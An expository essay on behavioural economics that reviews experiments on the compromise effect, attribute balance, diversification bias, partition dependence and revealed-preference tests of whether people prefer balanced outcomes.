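*Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict* (Levav, Kivetz and Cho, 2010) is probably the most informative test of the role losses play. In it, 200 students wrote about either their hopes or their obligations, to make them think about achieving good things or avoiding bad ones. They then chose among products in eight categories. Some products had attributes that help achieve something good, such as a camcorder's picture quality and zoom, and others had attributes that help avoid something bad, such as its weight and battery life. The compromise effect was larger when the attributes matched the student's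 frame of mind in 21 of 32 comparisons. For picture quality and zoom, it was 50 percentage points among students who wrote about hopes and 13 points among those who wrote about obligations. For weight and battery life, it was 11 points in the obligations group, while in the hopes group the middle option lost 31 points.

In another experiment, Levav and colleagues compared attributes that people want more of, such as sunny days, with those they want less of, such as rainy days. People strongly favoured the middle option when both attributes were desirable but chose the extremes when both were undesirable, which the researchers call a "pick-your-poison" effect.

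Counting disadvantages double can't explain this reversal, because the middle option has the smaller disadvantages in both cases. Levav and colleagues suggest that each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so two moderate losses are worse than one large one. If the scores of A, B and C measured nuisances, and harm grew with the square root of each score, B would do 11.0 units of harm and A and C only 10.2 each. How harm grows with the size of a loss therefore matters, as well as the extra weight on losses.

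This result counts against reading the compromise effect as a preference for balance. A person who values a balanced holiday shouldn't switch to a lopsided one because the brochure lists rainy days instead of sunny ones. The evidence is not overwhelming, since 11 of the 32 comparisons in the first experiment showed the opposite effect, though those differences were much smaller on average.

### Reasons and criticism

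Simonson himself proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. The middle option lets them say that they considered both attributes. It is also the safest choice, because the worst mistake they could make by choosing it is smaller than with either extreme.

The same three options show how this kind of caution works. Suppose only one of the two dimensions will matter, but the person doesn't know which. With A and B on offer, either choice could turn out 20 points worse than the other. With C also on offer, A or C could turn out 40 points worse than the best option, but B can never be more than 20 points worse. A cautious person who couldn't decide between A and B now has a reason to choose B, even if every point is worth the same to them. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about one's own tastes, but it isn't a preference for balance, because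 the reason for choosing B disappears once the person learns which dimension matters, while someone who values balance for its own sake would still want some of each.

If people choose the middle option mainly to avoid criticism from others, the compromise effect should be stronger when they expect others to judge them. This happened in Simonson's pilot study but not reliably in the main one. In the main study, the difference was significant among students at Simonson's own university, who took the warning about being judged more seriously than students elsewhere, but a subgroup result is weak evidence when the overall test has failed. The compromise effect also appeared among students promised confidentiality, so fear of others' criticism can't be its only cause.

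Simonson then asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. They thought choosing an option was less likely to attract criticism when it was the middle one, but no easier to justify. Sixty-five said they would be more inclined to criticise someone who tends not to pick middle options, and 35 said the reverse. Some described people who do pick them as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity".

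In a further study, 23 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. When they chose the middle option, 71% of the transcripts were longer than the median, compared with 32% when they chose another option. They were also more likely to say the decision was difficult and to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of their choice. Most explained their choice by the option's position, with remarks such as "I'll take the middle alternative". These remarks are weak evidence, because people can invent reasons after the fact. The longer deliberation is stronger evidence, and it suggests that people choose the middle when they are struggling to decide. People may also choose an option because it scores equally on different attributes, and *Context Effects without Context* (2005) separates this reason from the option's position among the alternatives.

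### What the menu says about other buyers

The middle option may also gain because the menu gives people information about what suits them. Someone shopping for a sleeping bag may know that they feel the cold about as much as most people do, but not what temperature rating they need. If the shop stocks what its customers buy, the middle bag is a good guess. If the shop then adds a warmer bag, it is reasonable for this person to choose a warmer one than before. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, argued that fully rational consumers could produce the effect by combining what they know about their tastes relative to other people's with what the market offers. Choosing the middle would then be neither a mistake nor evidence that they like balance.

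*Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) shows that the same behaviour can arise in a market equilibrium, where firms also respond to consumers' inferences. A firm may then introduce a "premium loss leader", an expensive product of needlessly high quality, because its presence affects what people buy from the rest of the range. In a laboratory, the menu may reflect only the experimenter's design, so a habit that works in a camera shop can mislead people unless they have reason to think that the experimenter copied a real range.

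In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997) measured how much of the effect comes from such inferences. They ran the usual experiment and also asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a line from low price and quality to high price and quality. They used the answers to calculate how large the effect would be if inference were its only cause. Inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of its variation between product categories. No other explanation here has such direct support, although people's answers about where the products lay could reflect a bias towards the middle.

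Information doesn't seem to fully explain the effect. Simonson and Tversky still found it among people who had all seen the same five cameras. *Testing the Role of Contextual Deliberation in the Compromise Effect* reports five experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, in which giving people information about the context did not eliminate it either. Those experiments were designed to test a different rational explanation, set out earlier in *Contextual Deliberation and Preference Construction*. On this view, people don't fully know their own preferences until they stop to think, and the menu affects how much they stand to gain from thinking.

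In the five experiments, limiting people's time, asking them to articulate their preferences and changing the order of the tasks each changed the size of the effect. Response time, used as a proxy for deliberation, accounted for about half of the effect. That half can't simply be added to the two-thirds that Zettelmeyer and colleagues attributed to inference, because the estimates come from different experiments and drawing an inference from a menu also takes time.

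A cleaner test would be to convince participants that the options were chosen at random. Those who favoured the middle only because they were using the menu to learn about other buyers would then stop, while those who were comparing losses and gains would continue.

### Attention during the choice

Psychologists have also modelled the compromise effect as a by-product of how people compare options. In evidence accumulation models, a person keeps a running tally for each option and chooses when one tally reaches a threshold or time runs out. Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, in *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, propose a version in which the person makes one comparison at a time, on a single dimension, between an option and something else, usually another option. While someone compares A with C on the second dimension, for example, A's tally rises in proportion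 to its 40-point lead, C's falls at the same rate and B's doesn't change.

In the model, the compromise effect depends on how long people spend on each comparison. B is in both close pairs (A and B, B and C), while A and C are each in only one. If people spend longer comparing similar options, most of their comparisons therefore involve B. Trueblood and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption was enough to produce the compromise effect, and that the effect reversed when they assumed people spend longer comparing dissimilar options. They then manipulated attention in experiments on the compromise, attraction and similarity effects, with 317 people in total, and report that the results support the model.

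The model also explains why rearranging the options on a screen can remove or reverse such effects. A person's values shouldn't depend on the layout, so a choice that changes with it looks more like an error than a preference. The other explanations don't obviously predict that layout would matter.

Eye-tracking studies suggest that people compare options in pairs, one attribute at a time. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) bases a simple formula on this evidence. To value an option, the formula divides its score on each attribute by the sum of its score and a rival's, then adds up the results across all attributes and rivals. With only A and B on offer, B gets 1.125 and A gets 0.875. Adding C increases B's lead over A from 0.25 to 0.375.

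With two options and two attributes, the formula always favours the option with the higher Nash product, which is the product of its scores (here 900 for B and 500 for A). So a way of comparing options can look exactly like a preference for balance when only two are on offer. The menu dependence appears only with three or more options.

The rectangle experiment by Trueblood et al. removes most of the other explanations. The 63 students had no purchase to justify and no market to learn from, and it is hard to see what they could have felt they were losing. On the trials that tested the compromise effect, all three rectangles had the same area, so the middle one was no worse a choice than the others. Each student saw each of two rectangles as the middle option on some trials and at the end of the range on others, whereas each shopper chose from a single menu of cameras. About 66% of the students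 showed the effect, but the average difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). This is suggestive evidence that comparison processes contribute to the effect, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to choices between cameras.

If preferences build up through repeated comparisons, hurried people should show a weaker compromise effect. Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, showed students three products for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds, then removed the information and asked them to choose at once. The compromise effect was significant after 6 and 8 seconds but not after 2 or 4. This counts against the idea that people spot the middle option and take it as a shortcut. The result fits repeated comparisons, but it also fits explanations based on weighing reasons or drawing inferences, which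 take time too. The hurried students chose the added extreme option 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three.

*Fast then slow* (Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2023) instead reports a significant reverse compromise effect when the options differed in objective value, meaning that people leaned away from the middle option. Crosetto and Gaudeul recorded which option each person thought was best at each moment, capturing both first choices and later revisions. The tendency to avoid the middle option grew at first and then faded. They take this as a sign that context effects are short-lived shortcuts, which people can overcome if they have the time and a reason to think.

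The two experiments may not conflict. When one option is worth more, further thought can correct a bad first choice. Pettibone's students chose between products that earlier participants had found about equally attractive, so there was no correct answer, and more time may only have allowed the comparisons to accumulate. An experiment could test this by tracking how the same people, under the same time limits, revise choices with and without a better option.

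## Equal scores and equal shares

In the compromise experiments, an option was moderate or extreme only in comparison with the other options. An option can also look moderate by itself if its scores are equal, like a camera that gets 50 out of 100 for both picture clarity and reliability. The marketing researcher Alexander Chernev calls this "attribute balance" and has tested whether people choose balanced options even when they aren't in the middle of those available.

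### Options with equal scores

In *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, Chernev (2004) asked 360 students to choose among cordless phones, wines and sunscreens. Products in the same category cost the same. The phones were rated out of 100 for battery life and sound quality, and all the phones on a menu had the same total. On one menu the phones scored (30, 70), (40, 60) and (50, 50), so the phone with equal scores was at the end of the range. Across the three categories, options with equal scores got 57% to 60% of choices when they were at the end, and the middle option got only 21%. When no option had equal scores, the middle one got 44%. Equal scores also seemed to help when there were only two options, and so no middle one, as the option with equal scores got 65% of choices.

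Chernev (2005), in *Context Effects without a Context*, ran a similar test with 429 students. They chose among MP3 players rated for features and ease of use, and among electronic organisers rated for applications and reliability. All ratings were on 10-point scales, and prices were again equal. The table combines the results for the two products.

| Position of the option with equal scores | Its share | Middle option's share |
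|---|---|---|
| At one end | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| At the other end | 63.3% | 25.5% |
| In the middle | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Not on offer (first menu) | – | 47.0% |
| Not on offer (second menu) | – | 48.2% |

Equal scores were enough to reverse the compromise effect. When neither of two options had equal scores, adding a third raised the relative share of the option that became the middle one by 7.8 percentage points. When the other original option had equal scores, adding a third lowered the middle option's relative share by 6.5 points.

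Chernev told about half of the students in advance that they would have to justify their choices. If people choose equal scores because they are easy to defend, this warning should make options with equal scores more popular. The share choosing the option with equal scores rose from 50% to 55% when it was at one end and from 58% to 69% when it was at the other. The clearest change was a fall from 19.4% to 8.7% in the share choosing the option that was neither in the middle nor equal. Chernev had also predicted that the warning would strengthen the compromise effect mainly on menus without equal scores. The results were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant.

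The students who had received the warning also said which option was easiest to justify. When the middle option had equal scores, 75% named it, but only 52% had chosen it. Some students evidently saw a good argument for equal scores but did not want the product.

### Equal outcomes or equal numbers

Fixed concave preferences could explain most of Chernev's results, but not the compromise effect. If a person scores each phone by adding the square roots of its two ratings, the (50, 50) phone gets 14.14, the (40, 60) phone 14.07 and the (30, 70) phone 13.84. The (50, 50) phone therefore ranks first on any menu of these phones that includes it, wherever it falls in the range.

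The experiments provide little evidence of how strongly students preferred equal scores. The options on each menu had the same total, so a student gave up no points by choosing equal scores, and even slight curvature in the student's utility function would have been enough to produce that choice. Chernev's phone experiment can't show whether students would have accepted a lower total to get equal scores.

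The other difficulty is that the scores are equal only because both attributes use the same scale. Chernev expects the effect to weaken when one rating is out of 100 and the other out of 7, or when one attribute is in megabytes and the other in inches, because people could then no longer match one number against the other. The formula Chernev proposes for the effect multiplies the gap between an option's scores by a coefficient that is 1 when the scales are identical and can fall to 0 when they differ. A preference about the phones themselves would not need this coefficient, since the scale a shop uses to report battery life doesn't change how long the battery lasts.

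Neither paper reports an experiment that changed the scales, but one would be easy to run. Participants could choose between two phones rated (50, 50) and (60, 40) for battery life and sound, then choose again with battery life rated on a stricter scale. The same phones might then score (33, 50) and (40, 40), so the second phone would now have the equal scores. People who understood both scales and cared about the phones themselves should choose the same phone both times, while people who liked matching numbers would switch from the first phone to the second.

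The existing evidence suggests that the effect comes from how people read the numbers. In another of the 2004 experiments, 133 students were asked to identify the least extreme option. Some of them first did an exercise comparing phones on one attribute at a time. When an option at one end of the range had equal scores, 46% of these students named the middle option as the least extreme, compared with 19% of those who had not done the exercise. The exercise contained no information about the products they later judged, so it must have changed how they read the ratings.

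The reasons people gave support the same conclusion. Chernev asked students to predict what a cautious or a daring person would choose, and to explain their predictions. One wrote "because it's 50-50, you can't go wrong", and another said that identical ratings meant "no sacrifices made". But choosing a camera rated (50, 50) over one rated (60, 40) does sacrifice ten points of picture clarity. *Perceptual Focus Effects in Choice* (2007) also found that the look of the numbers can affect what people choose. When several options had the same score on an attribute, more people chose the one with a different score.

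Ratings might still be informative. If a 50 meant "better than half the phones on the market" for both attributes, a phone with equal scores would have no particular weak point, and someone might reasonably want that. The effect could then reflect a preference about outcomes, but that would depend on whether the scales' designers had made them comparable.

### Variety chosen in advance

People can also balance by dividing something, such as money or a series of choices, among several options. In a 1990 experiment, Simonson asked students to choose three snacks to eat on three different days. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% when they chose one each day. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) describes this experiment and repeats it with 378 students, six kinds of snack and classes a week apart. Of the students who chose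 in advance, 25 out of 56 picked three different snacks, compared with 3 out of 41 of those who chose week by week.

Students might want variety because they are unsure what they like. Read and Loewenstein therefore let some of them taste every snack before choosing, but these students chose just as much variety. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the snacks included Snickers bars and Oreo cookies, and students probably learn little from tasting those again. Read and Loewenstein also checked whether students who chose week by week wanted variety but forgot what they had already eaten. Reminding them of their earlier choices made no significant difference.

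Students who had chosen snacks in advance later said whether they would rather have a different one that day. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted to change at least once, and 31 of those wanted less variety than they had planned. Random changes of mind would mostly have added variety. Read and Loewenstein conclude that people plan more variety than they will want, and call this the diversification bias. But 47 of the 84 would have changed nothing, so the plan apparently suited many students.

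They argue that this happens partly because people picture the snacks as closer together in time than they will be, and so expect to get tired of their favourite. They also argue that people treat choices presented together as a package, which seems to call for a mixture. They tested this on Halloween with 38 children. All 13 children who picked two chocolate bars at one house took one of each kind. The other 25 picked one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, less than a minute apart, and only 12 of them ended up with one of each.

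The contrast is striking, but the sample is small, and about half is also what we would expect if the children liked both bars equally and picked at random. In that case, they lost nothing by taking one of each. The experiment shows that grouping choices together changes what children choose, but it can't show that they were worse off.

### Retirement savings

Larger sums are at stake in American workplace pensions, where employees divide their contributions among a list of funds. Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some savers follow a "1/n strategy", putting an equal share in each of the n funds on offer. These savers put more money in stocks when their plan offers more stock funds.

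Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix* gives their figures for 170 plans, sorted into three equal groups by the proportion of stock funds they offered. In the lowest group, stocks made up 37% of the options and 49% of the money. The figures were 65% and 60% in the middle group, and 81% and 64% in the highest. If everyone had split their money evenly across all the options, the share in stocks would have risen by 44 percentage points from the lowest group to the highest, but it rose by about 15. Thaler calculated that a rational investor would respond to a similar change in the options by raising their share in stocks only from 50% to 53%.

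Employers may choose funds that suit their staff, which would produce the same pattern without anyone splitting evenly. To check for this, Thaler and Benartzi followed one company that changed its list of funds twice. Employees put more into stocks after the company added stock funds, and again after it removed a bond fund. These results help rule out that explanation, though they come from only one company.

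Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, found a different pattern in the records of more than half a million individual savers in about 640 plans, which offered between 4 and 59 funds. The typical saver used three or four funds however many the plan offered, and fewer than 0.5% used them all. Among roughly 20,000 new savers who used between two and five funds, about a third split their money approximately evenly among them. So even splits are common, but mostly among the few funds that savers have picked for themselves.

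Huberman and Jiang found a correlation between the proportion of stock funds on offer and the proportion of money in stocks in plans with ten funds or fewer, but not in plans with more than ten. Most plans offered a similar proportion of stock funds, which would make a modest effect hard to detect, but the records still seem to be better evidence of what individuals do than plan averages are. They also suggest that the options offered influence choices most when there are few of them, as in a survey that asks people to weigh health, wealth, freedom and fairness.

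### How grouping changes the split

If people lean towards equal shares, how the options are grouped should affect the result. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, call this partition dependence. They found it when people divided money among beneficiaries, planned future consumption and chose from menus.

In one of their experiments, described in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (2020), graduate students divided financial aid among families in six income brackets. Some students saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one for everyone above that. Others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. An equal split would give families below $75,000 five-sixths of the money on the first list and one-sixth on the second. Most people think poorer students need more aid, so they don't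 split the money equally, but their answers tend to fall between the split they believe is right and an equal one. The 2020 paper found that the brackets still influenced answers in the same way when participants saw both lists and randomly assigned themselves to one.

*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated three of the experiments in a preregistered study of 607 Americans. For financial aid, the groups differed by 2.12 standard deviations, which is smaller than the original 3.54 but still very large.

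The charity experiment replicated less well. It asked people to divide a gift among several funds in stages. In Li's version, they first split it between American and international funds, then split the American part among particular American funds. With one international fund and four American ones, an equal split would give the international fund 20% on a single list but 50% in stages. The original difference was 1.34 standard deviations, and Li's was 0.43. The replication plan had replaced funds local to the original participants with national ones, which may have mattered. In Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), the reviewer Leonardo Cohen also warned that the instructions could mislead. People had to divide 100% at each stage, and some might not realise that the later 100% was only part of the gift, so some of the effect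 could be confusion about percentages.

Later studies did not find some versions of the effect. Fox and colleagues reported that people who picked sweets from several bowls spread their choices across the bowls, but Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in three experiments with 300 participants. Fox and colleagues also found weaker partition dependence among people with more experience of the options, but Li did not find this with wine.

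Li also measured how much each person wanted variety, and this did not predict how strongly the grouping affected them. If partition dependence came from a taste for balance, the people with the strongest taste should have shown it most. Partition dependence also appears in judgements of probability, where a taste for balance can't explain it, since nobody wants rain and sunshine to be equally likely for the sake of balance. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, argue that people lean towards an even spread when they distribute belief as well as money. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025) tested this for judgements made with little information. People clearly gave higher probabilities when a question about the weather suggested two possibilities than when it suggested many. The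 results were mixed for a question about sport, and there was no effect for one about business.

Grouping can also change decisions about who receives a scarce good. In *Grouping Promotes Equality* (2015), people allocated transplant organs in a hypothetical scenario. They were more likely to maximise the total benefit when the patients appeared as individuals or as one group. When the same kind of patients appeared as two arbitrary groups, people divided the organs more equally, which somewhat reduced the total benefit. Treating groups equally is often a serious moral aim, but it is hard to see why it should apply to groups made up by an experimenter.

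### Splitting one value in two

Suppose a survey asks people to divide 100 points among health, wealth, freedom and fairness, and someone gives 25 to each. If the survey listed physical and mental health separately, the same person, still dividing equally, would give 20 to each of the five values, and health's total would rise from 25 to 40.

| How the survey lists the values | Health in total | Each of the others |
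|---|---|---|
| Four values | 25 | 25 |
| Five values, with health split in two | 40 | 20 |
| Four values first, then health divided in two | 25 | 25 |

Real answers are probably a mixture of habit and opinion. Someone might, on reflection, want to give health 55 points and the others 15 each, but give answers halfway between this and an equal split. Health would then get 40 points on the list of four values and 47.5 on the list of five. This change of 7.5 is half of the 15 points by which the equal split moved, so a researcher who used both lists could estimate the strength of the habit and work back to 55, assuming the habit is equally strong on both lists. A researcher with only one list can't separate habit from opinion.

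The same problem affects rules that score outcomes, including concave ones. If one outcome scores 80 for health and 50 for wealth, and another scores 50 for health and 90 for wealth, the second has the higher Nash product (4,500 against 4,000). Splitting health into physical and mental health, each with the original health score, changes the products to 320,000 for the first outcome and 225,000 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The ranking under a plain sum reverses too. Only the minimum is unaffected, because repeating a score doesn't change the lowest one. Giving every value equal weight in a product therefore doesn't avoid favouring some values, because the choice of what to list already favours some of them.

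### When an even split makes sense

A reasonable defence of splitting evenly is that people often don't know how much each thing matters to them. Suppose someone has 100 hours to divide between health and freedom. One matters four times as much as the other (weights of 0.8 and 0.2), but the person has no idea which. The benefit to each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives a weighted total of 7.1 whichever one matters more. Someone who knew which mattered more would spend 94 hours on it and get 8.2. Someone who guessed and spent 94 hours on the guess would get 8.2 if right and 3.9 if wrong, for an average of 6.1. Without more information, no other split does better on average than the even one.

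If every hour were worth the same, all divisions would have the same average, and an even split would appeal only to someone who wanted to avoid the worst case. Equal scores on a camera can be attractive for a similar reason, if the two ratings are comparable. Huberman and Jiang likewise accept that splitting money evenly among a few chosen funds can be rational. The defence also fits Fox and colleagues' finding that grouping has less influence on people with stronger preferences.

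Uncertainty can't justify an even split on every list, however. Suppose someone is equally unsure about health, wealth, freedom and fairness, and a survey then divides health into physical and mental health. They should still give health a quarter of the total, with an eighth for each part. Giving each of the five items a fifth makes sense only if the person learned something from the new list, perhaps that whoever wrote it had good reason to treat mental health as a separate concern. In most of these experiments the grouping was arbitrary, so participants could learn nothing relevant from it.

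## Choices made under changing trade-offs

Splitting 100 points evenly requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show how much people would give up for balance. To find that out, economists change the rate of exchange and observe whether people divide the points differently.

### What changing prices reveal

Suppose someone has 60 tokens to divide between themselves and a stranger, and each token is worth one point of money to whoever gets it. If the person gives both payoffs equal weight, the square-root rule, the product and the minimum all lead to 30 points each. Maximizing the total also allows that split, so this choice can't distinguish the four rules. If each token is instead worth two points to the stranger, the rules lead to different splits.

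| Rule | Points kept and given, equal token values | Points kept and given, tokens worth double to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (r = 1) | Any division | 0 and 120 |
| Sum of square roots (r = ½) | 30 and 30 | 20 and 80 |
| Product (r → 0) | 30 and 30 | 30 and 60 |
| Minimum (r → −∞) | 30 and 30 | 40 and 40 |

The price of giving is the number of points a person loses for each point the stranger gains, here ½. With equal weights and r below 1, the person chooses

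stranger's payoff ÷ own payoff = (1 ÷ price of giving)^(1/(1−r))

The lower a person's exponent r, the less their division of the payoffs responds to the price. Someone with a low r keeps the payoffs close together even when this greatly reduces the total.

The same choices also show the shape of a person's indifference curves. The affordable divisions form a straight line, and if a person chooses a point between its ends, a smooth indifference curve through that point must just touch the line there. The price therefore gives the curve's slope at that point, and choices at other prices give slopes at other points. Because the lines cross, a new choice can also contradict an earlier one, which is impossible with only one choice.

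### Indifference curves over ordinary goods

According to Moscati's *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004), the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone made the first known attempt to measure indifference curves in 1930. He asked a woman to compare a bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, with more than 200 other combinations of the two. He then drew a curve between the combinations she preferred to the original and those she liked less, and did the same with overcoats.

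Thurstone assumed that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the quantity of each good. This gives the same indifference curves as a weighted product, so his curves had to be convex. The assumption had some support. Logarithms fitted the answers better than other psychological formulas did, and the weights he estimated from choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats predicted the choices between shoes and overcoats fairly well. In *The Measurement of Value* he recalled the results as "quite encouraging", but he had published figures for only one person, whose choices were hypothetical.

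W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that imaginary choices prove little, and that an experiment with real goods would take so long that the person's tastes would change. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Masanao Toda tried to meet both objections in an experiment published in 1969. They asked seven students to draw indifference curves for money and pens, then for money and French pastries, with each curve passing through a reference bundle. If a randomly chosen bundle lay above the curve, the student received it. If it lay below, the student received the reference bundle, so an inaccurate curve could leave students with the bundle they liked less. They had to eat the pastries on the spot.

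Most of the curves were convex, but two students drew concave stretches for pens and two did so for pastries. MacCrimmon and Toda attributed this to carelessness. They had explained the contradictions to the students and let them correct their curves, and Moscati suspects there would have been more anomalies otherwise. Later, MacCrimmon and Siu (1974), in *Making Trade-Offs*, extended the method into an interactive computer program and reported that the resulting curves matched people's subsequent choices surprisingly well.

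Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, ran a much more thorough test with milkshakes. Each of their 24 participants made 504 choices between combinations of a fatty milkshake and a sugary one, and after about one choice in five, a pump delivered the drinks into the participant's mouth. The fitted curves were substantially convex for 18 of the 24. This is good evidence of convexity for milkshakes, but people could mix the two in their mouths, and fat and sugar may simply taste better together. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same people want a mixture of health and freedom.

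### Dividing money with a stranger

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied the method to generosity using a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. Each of 176 economics students made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session, each dividing 40 to 100 tokens under a different budget. The budgets varied how many points a token was worth to each person, so that students gave up between 25 cents and four dollars for each dollar the recipient received. Andreoni and Miller then paid out one randomly chosen decision per student, at ten cents a point.

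About 43% of the students followed one of three simple rules exactly. Andreoni and Miller grouped the others by the rule closest to their choices and fitted an exponent to each group.

| Rule | Students who followed it exactly | Share including approximate followers | Exponent r for approximate followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 40 (23%) | 47% | 0.62 |
| Equalise the payoffs | 25 (14%) | 30% | −0.35 |
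| Maximise the total | 11 (6%) | 22% | 0.67 |

These exponents imply very different responses to the price of giving. When that price halves, the ratio of the recipient's payoff to the student's own rises by a factor of about 1.7 in the group closest to equalising, 6 in the group closest to selfishness and 8 in the group closest to maximising the total. The groups closest to selfishness and to maximising the total have similar exponents and differ mainly in the weight on the student's own payoff, which is 0.76 and 0.58 respectively. How selfish people are is therefore a separate question from how much they dislike lopsided outcomes.

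If the same exponents applied to the job offers described at the start, with pay and free time weighted equally, only the group with r = −0.35 would choose the balanced job over the one with more total points.

Averages hide most of this variation. When students divided 60 tokens that were worth one point to themselves and two to the recipient, they kept an average of 40.6 points and gave 38.8. Someone who always equalised points would have chosen almost exactly this split, but only one student in seven always equalised. When the token values were reversed, students kept an average of 94.6 points and gave 12.7. A reader might conclude that people like balance or that they don't care about it, depending on which average they saw.

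Andreoni and Miller had so few choices per person that they had to pool students to estimate the exponents. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, solved this problem by having 76 people at Berkeley each make 50 choices with a pointer on a graph of the possible payoffs. Twenty people (26%) always kept everything, two maximised the total and two came close to equalising payoffs. Strict equalising was much rarer than in the earlier experiment, perhaps partly because it is harder to do exactly 50 times with a pointer than eight times with a calculator.

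Fisman and colleagues fitted a separate exponent for each person. A positive exponent means that a person spends a larger share of the budget on the recipient as giving gets cheaper, which raises the total payoff. A negative one means that they spend a smaller share, which keeps the payoffs closer together. The researchers left out people who were almost entirely selfish and those whose choices were too inconsistent, which left 45. The exponent was close to 1 for two people, between 0.1 and 0.9 for 22, close to 0 for five, moderately negative for 14, and strongly negative for two. So 24 of the 45 leaned towards a larger total and 16 towards a smaller gap.

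Both payoffs were in money, so equality had a clear meaning that it lacks for health and freedom. But the payoffs went to two different people. A student who equalised them may have been trying to be fair to the other person, which doesn't imply that the student wants a balance of different goods in their own life.

### What Afriat's theorem leaves open

Almost all of Andreoni and Miller's students made choices that fit a single ranking. Eighteen of the 176 violated GARP or a related consistency condition, but only three did so by more than a small margin. Andreoni and Miller also simulated random choosers, of whom 78% violated the conditions with eight budgets and 95% with eleven. Fisman and colleagues' test was harder to pass by chance, since all 25,000 of their simulated random choosers failed it. If the budgets had been shrunk by up to 10% when comparing bundles, 54 of the 76 real participants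 would have passed, but only 12 of the simulated ones.

It is tempting to read this as evidence that people have convex preferences. The economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem in 1967 that explains why it isn't. For a finite number of choices from straight-line budgets, these three statements are equivalent:

- The choices satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function explains the choices, and it never reaches a point where no nearby change would be an improvement.
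- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains the choices.

The second statement allows indifference curves of any shape and the third allows only convex ones, but any set of choices that satisfies one also satisfies the other. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2021) therefore says that choices from linear budgets cannot test for concavity.

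The proof constructs the concave function. If the choices satisfy GARP, it is possible to find a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each choice t such that, for every pair of choices s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at the prices of choice t)

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value, across all the choices, of

Uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x − cost of bundle t, both at the prices of choice t)

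Each of these expressions describes a flat plane, and taking the lowest plane at each point gives a concave surface. The inequalities ensure that bundle t gets exactly Uₜ. Anything else the person could have afforded at the time costs no more than bundle t, so it gets at most Uₜ. The concave function therefore explains every choice, whatever the person's real preferences are.

For example, someone whose utility is x² + y² strictly prefers extremes. They value 30 points each at 1,800, but 60 points for one person and none for the other at 3,600. They give all the tokens to whichever person, themselves or the stranger, gets more points per token. Someone who maximises x + y makes the same choices. Since x + y is weakly concave, a concave rule fits the choices of a person who dislikes every mixture.

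Andreoni and Miller acknowledge this in a footnote about students who chose only the ends of the budget lines. Their best evidence comes from budgets where tokens were worth the same to both people. Of the 11 students who otherwise maximised the total, three divided these tokens evenly, which someone with utility x² + y² would never do. Six kept them all, which fits either preference. The selfish students' choices are no more informative. Fisman and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because only eight people passed GARP exactly and all eight always kept everything.

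Choices between the ends of the budget line are more informative. A person who splits tokens 30–30 when they could have had 60–0 or 0–60 shows that they find the mixture at least as good as either extreme. The exponent r then measures how much of the total they would give up to stay near equality. However, choices on straight budget lines can't reveal a taste for extremes, because anyone with r above 1 always chooses one end of the line and can't be distinguished from someone with r = 1.

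An exponent near zero is also ambiguous. The product rule with equal weights always spends half the budget on each person, which is the midpoint of every budget line. Someone who picks midpoints out of habit therefore passes GARP perfectly and appears to be maximising the Nash product. One of Fisman and colleagues' participants, with a fitted exponent of −0.01 and a weight of 0.51 on their own payoff, could have been doing either. An experimenter could distinguish the two by cutting off one end of the line. If people had to pass at least 20 of 60 tokens, the midpoint would move from 30 tokens passed to 40, but the product would still be highest at 30.

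### Budgets that aren't straight

Suppose someone chooses (10, 2) over (7, 7) on one occasion and (2, 10) over (7, 7) on another. If their preferences were convex, the midpoint (6, 6) would be at least as good as the worse of the two bundles they chose. If more of each good is better, (7, 7) is better than (6, 6), so it would also be better than a bundle they chose over it. Their preferences therefore can't be convex if more is better.

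Straight budget lines can't isolate a pattern of choosing (10, 2) over (7, 7) in one case and (2, 10) over (7, 7) in another. Any straight line through (10, 2) that puts (7, 7) within budget also puts (2, 10) strictly within budget, and any line through (2, 10) that allows (7, 7) does the same for (10, 2). Choosing (10, 2) on the first line and (2, 10) on the second would therefore be contradictory and violate GARP. If the edge of the budget bulges outwards, each budget can include (7, 7) and the chosen extreme but exclude the other extreme. The choices are then consistent with a fixed ranking, but not with a convex one.

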